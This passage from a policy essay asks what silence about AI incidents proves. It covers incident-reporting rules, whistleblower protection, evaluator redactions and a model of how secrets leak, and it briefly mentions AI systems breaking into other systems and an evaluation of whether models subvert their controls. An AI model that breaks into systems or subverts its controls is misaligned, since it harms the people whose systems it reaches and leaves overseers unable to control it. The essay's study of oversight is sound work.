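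If reports stayed confidential, a wider definition would help regulators but not the public, unless regulators also published the number of reports from each developer. Lawmakers could also require a *nil return*, a signed statement at the end of each period that the developer knows of no reportable incident. It would be most useful if it also listed the doubtful cases the developer considered and decided not to report.

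The table adds these changes one at a time to the invented example of 100 developer-quarters. Under its assumptions, a wider definition with a firm deadline leads developers to file all the delayed reports and to report four of the six incidents they had judged not reportable. Requiring a nil return leads them to report the other two. The last row adds a duty to search for incidents, which uncovers half of the 20 that nobody had noticed.

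| Rules | Quarters with no incident on the public record | Chance that such a quarter contains an incident | Share of known incidents missing from the public record that were concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 94 | 36% | 14% |
| Wider definition, confidential reports | 94 | 36% | 14% |
| Published counts for each developer | 84 | 29% | 50% |
| Nil returns listing rejected cases | 82 | 27% | 100% |
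| Duty to search | 72 | 17% | 100% |

A wider definition alone changes nothing for the public, because the additional reports go only to the regulator. Published counts make silence somewhat more reassuring, and nil returns add little to that. Nil returns mainly help later, if evidence emerges that a developer knew of an incident it had not reported. In the example, no innocent explanation then remains. Real cases would be less clear, because the person signing the return may not know of an incident that other staff know about, as happened with the paralegal at Cruise.

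A false nil return might also be easier to punish than silence. SB 53 already forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Whether a false nil return would break that rule depends on its wording and on the incident, so a law that introduces nil returns should specify whether a false one is a violation.

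### The cost of over-reporting

Wider reporting duties would produce far more reports, perhaps including many of the tens of thousands of cases under investigation in September. A regulator that spent an hour on each of 30,000 reports would need about 17 full-time staff for a year, and most of the cases would be harmless. A serious report could easily go unread among them, much as the warnings about Pearl Harbor did.

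Developers might also search less if each incident they found meant more paperwork and more press coverage. A duty to search would counter this only if a regulator checked that they were searching properly.

These drawbacks are a reason to vary the kind of report rather than keep the definition as narrow as California's. Developers could report each break-in to another organisation's systems within days, but give only a quarterly count of near misses, along with the number of runs they had monitored. Instead of reading about every near miss, a regulator could check the counts against a random sample of the developer's logs, as the American hospital inspectors did with medical records.

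## Whether employees and outside evaluators would have spoken

A developer that hides an incident depends on the silence of everyone else who knows about it. Its engineers could tell a regulator or a reporter, and outside evaluators with access to its systems could publish what they find. Long silence is a sign that nothing happened if many people would have known of an incident and felt free to speak, but it is a much weaker sign if only a few would have known or if they feared for their jobs.

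### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, but the public did not learn of the intrusion until July 2024, when the *New York Times* published a story that The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

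Two people familiar with the incident told the *Times* that OpenAI had not made it public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought the incident did not threaten national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

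The point about customers is reasonable, since laws on data breaches mostly protect personal information. The point about national security is weaker, because the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out who the hacker was. Still, executives who wanted secrecy would be unlikely to have told the whole staff. It seems more likely that OpenAI judged the incident not reportable than that it set out to conceal it, although it would have made the same decision if it had wanted to avoid headlines.

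The case also shows that a large group of employees can keep quiet for more than a year. Many of them may have thought the intrusion unimportant, but not all did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information, but that the real reason was political. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. After he left, he alluded to the breach on a podcast.

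### The non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

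Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had also promised not to criticise them.

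The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Before May 2024, anyone reassured by how rarely former employees criticised OpenAI was relying on evidence that was weaker than it seemed, and could not have known this because the agreements were secret.

The release did not end former employees' duty of confidentiality. They could now call the company reckless, but describing an unpublished break-in might still have put them in breach of contract. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind addressed this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

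### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

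The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

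These accounts agree on some of the facts. Korbak confirms that he talked to METR, and the letter confirms that Balesni shared materials. The two sides disagree about whether this broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason. The text of the policy and the messages the researchers sent would settle much of the dispute.

OpenAI's other employees have reason to be more careful whichever side is right. They have seen a colleague lose his job after dealing with an evaluator the company had invited, and they may not know what he did wrong, if anything. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The researchers are not neutral, but their fear is plausible. OpenAI could reduce it by explaining, even in general terms, what staff may tell an evaluator.

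None of this is evidence of a particular hidden incident. A company might dismiss people for leaking training methods or product plans as readily as for leaking news of a break-in, and OpenAI has not said what information was involved. The press coverage does not report that any of the three accused OpenAI of hiding a specific incident, though they had a motive and an audience for doing so. They may, however, still be bound by confidentiality to OpenAI. Concluding that they must have found something terrible would be the furtive fallacy.

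### Whistleblowers under California law

SB 53, the California law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents, also protects some employees who speak up. A developer of frontier models may not punish them for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. The protection has three limits:

- **Who may speak.** It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
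- **Whom they may tell.** They may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.
- **What they may disclose.** They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to their report. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

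SB 53 strongly protects a small set of disclosures. It does not cover an engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a hidden break-in, or a safety researcher who tells a journalist or METR. Korbak's conversations with METR would therefore not be protected on their own, even if his account is accurate. Disclosing a break-in like the one at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not be protected either, because the developer did not have to report it and it posed no catastrophic risk. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, and it might cover some of these cases. Under SB 53, silence from safety staff is thus better evidence that there was no catastrophic risk than that there was no ordinary break-in.

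### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators do not depend on the developer for their careers as employees do, but they need its permission for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

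| Evaluation | Access | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of one report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six staff, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
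| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Staff on site for six weeks to review alignment tests | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to safety would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company will let evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that redactions must fall within predefined categories. But Anthropic decides which passages do, so METR cannot overrule a redaction it thinks is unjustified.

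The first results under closer access were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment describes a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories EconoTimes reported. Either this assessment had its own terms, or those categories cover a great deal.

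By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms, which included a veto, and Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only a risk report, so there was far less to redact, and the lack of redactions doesn't show that the veto was better. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that the developer will want to keep private, so a longer list of redactions can be a sign of better access.

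A marked redaction is much more useful to readers than an unmarked gap, because they know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, and can ask about it. If a developer could redact an incident and forbid the evaluator to mention the redaction, the published report would look the same as one from a developer with nothing to redact.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. This criticism seems right for the two pilots in the table, which are limited in scope and length.

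An evaluator's silence is informative only about what the evaluation's scope allowed them to find. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. A reviewer doing that might never open the log of a break-in. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is closer to covering such incidents, since one of its four subjects is whether models try to subvert their controls while OpenAI is using them internally.

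Apollo also obtained the right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. By 4 December it had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Disclosing the limits is awkward for OpenAI but helps readers, who might otherwise take an inconclusive report as reassurance.

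As an invented example of how the limits combine, suppose a concealed incident has a 25% chance of falling within an evaluator's scope. If it does, the evaluator has a 50% chance of noticing it and, if it notices, an 80% chance of publishing it without a redaction that hides it. The evaluator therefore has a 10% chance (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8) of exposing the incident. Widening the scope to cover everything would raise that to 40%, while ending redactions would raise it only to 12.5%.

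### Grimes's model of leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a secret lasts. He assumed that each person who knows it has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them exposes it within a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes then treated exposure as an event that arrives at random at a rate of φ per year, so that the chance of exposure within t years is

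L(t) = 1 − exp(−φt).

He estimated p from three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and an FBI scandal over unsound forensic evidence. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of coming out in under four years.

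The journal published a correction within months. The original formula can give wrong results when the number of people who know the secret changes, for instance because some die. Suppose that 1,000 people know a secret, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a year, and that all are alive after 10 years but only 100 after 40. Using the number still alive, the formula gives a 61% chance of exposure within 10 years and a 33% chance within 40. The chance cannot fall over time, because a secret exposed by year 10 has also been exposed by year 40. A correct calculation adds up the risk from each year, using the number of people alive in that year.

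Grimes used only secrets that had been exposed, which is a more serious problem for readers of incident records. Suppose that 10 of 100 secrets leak after an average of two years, and the other 90 are still secret after five. Someone who studied only the 10 would count 10 leaks in 20 years of secrecy, or one every two years. Counting all 100 gives 10 leaks in 470 years, or one every 47 years. Researchers cannot easily correct for this, because they do not know how many secrets remain hidden.

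Grimes's generous headcounts have the opposite effect, lowering his estimate of p. He counted the NSA's whole workforce as knowing about the surveillance, although many of them probably did not. If only a tenth of them knew, each person who knew would have been about ten times as likely to leak as he estimated. It is therefore unclear whether his figure for p is too high or too low.

His result about enormous conspiracies holds even if his estimate of p, each person's chance of exposing the secret in a given year, is well off, but it doesn't apply to small ones. With p at four in a million, the chance that any of 30 people would expose a secret in a given year is about 0.01%. The model therefore doesn't show that a developer could not keep an incident quiet, because very few people may know about it.

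### Thirty people or five

Suppose instead that each person who knows of a concealed incident has an independent 2% chance of speaking in a given year. If 30 people know, the chance that at least one speaks that year is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If only five know, it is about 10%.

Unlike the developer's silence, the silence of people who would have known about a concealed incident can lower the probability of concealment. In the invented example of 100 developer-quarters, 2 of the 94 silent quarters (2.1%) contain a concealed incident. Suppose only concealed incidents leak. After a year, the probability of concealment in a quarter that is still silent falls to about 1.2% if 30 people know of each concealed incident, but only to 1.9% if five do.

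The 2% is a guess, and the 2023 intrusion suggests it may be too high. If 300 employees had known about the intrusion, each with a 2% chance of speaking in a year, the chance of all of them keeping quiet for 15 months would have been about 1 in 2,000. A 50% chance of silence would require each person's chance of speaking to be about 0.18% a year. At that rate, 30 people would have only about a 5% chance of exposing a secret in a year. Employees might be readier to speak about something more serious than the intrusion, but we can't tell how much readier from a single case.

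The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because people at the same company work under the same contracts and fear the same managers. Suppose that half of all developers silence their staff completely, while employees at the other half each have a 4% chance of speaking. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 30 employees speaks falls from 45% to 35%. A year without leaks would also make it more likely that the developer silences its staff.

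Silence over a short period is even weaker evidence that no incident occurred. If 30 people at Google knew about Gemini's break-ins, and each had a 2% chance per year of speaking publicly, the chance that any of them would have done so within seven weeks was only about 8%. Their silence in early September was therefore very weak evidence that Google had no incident.
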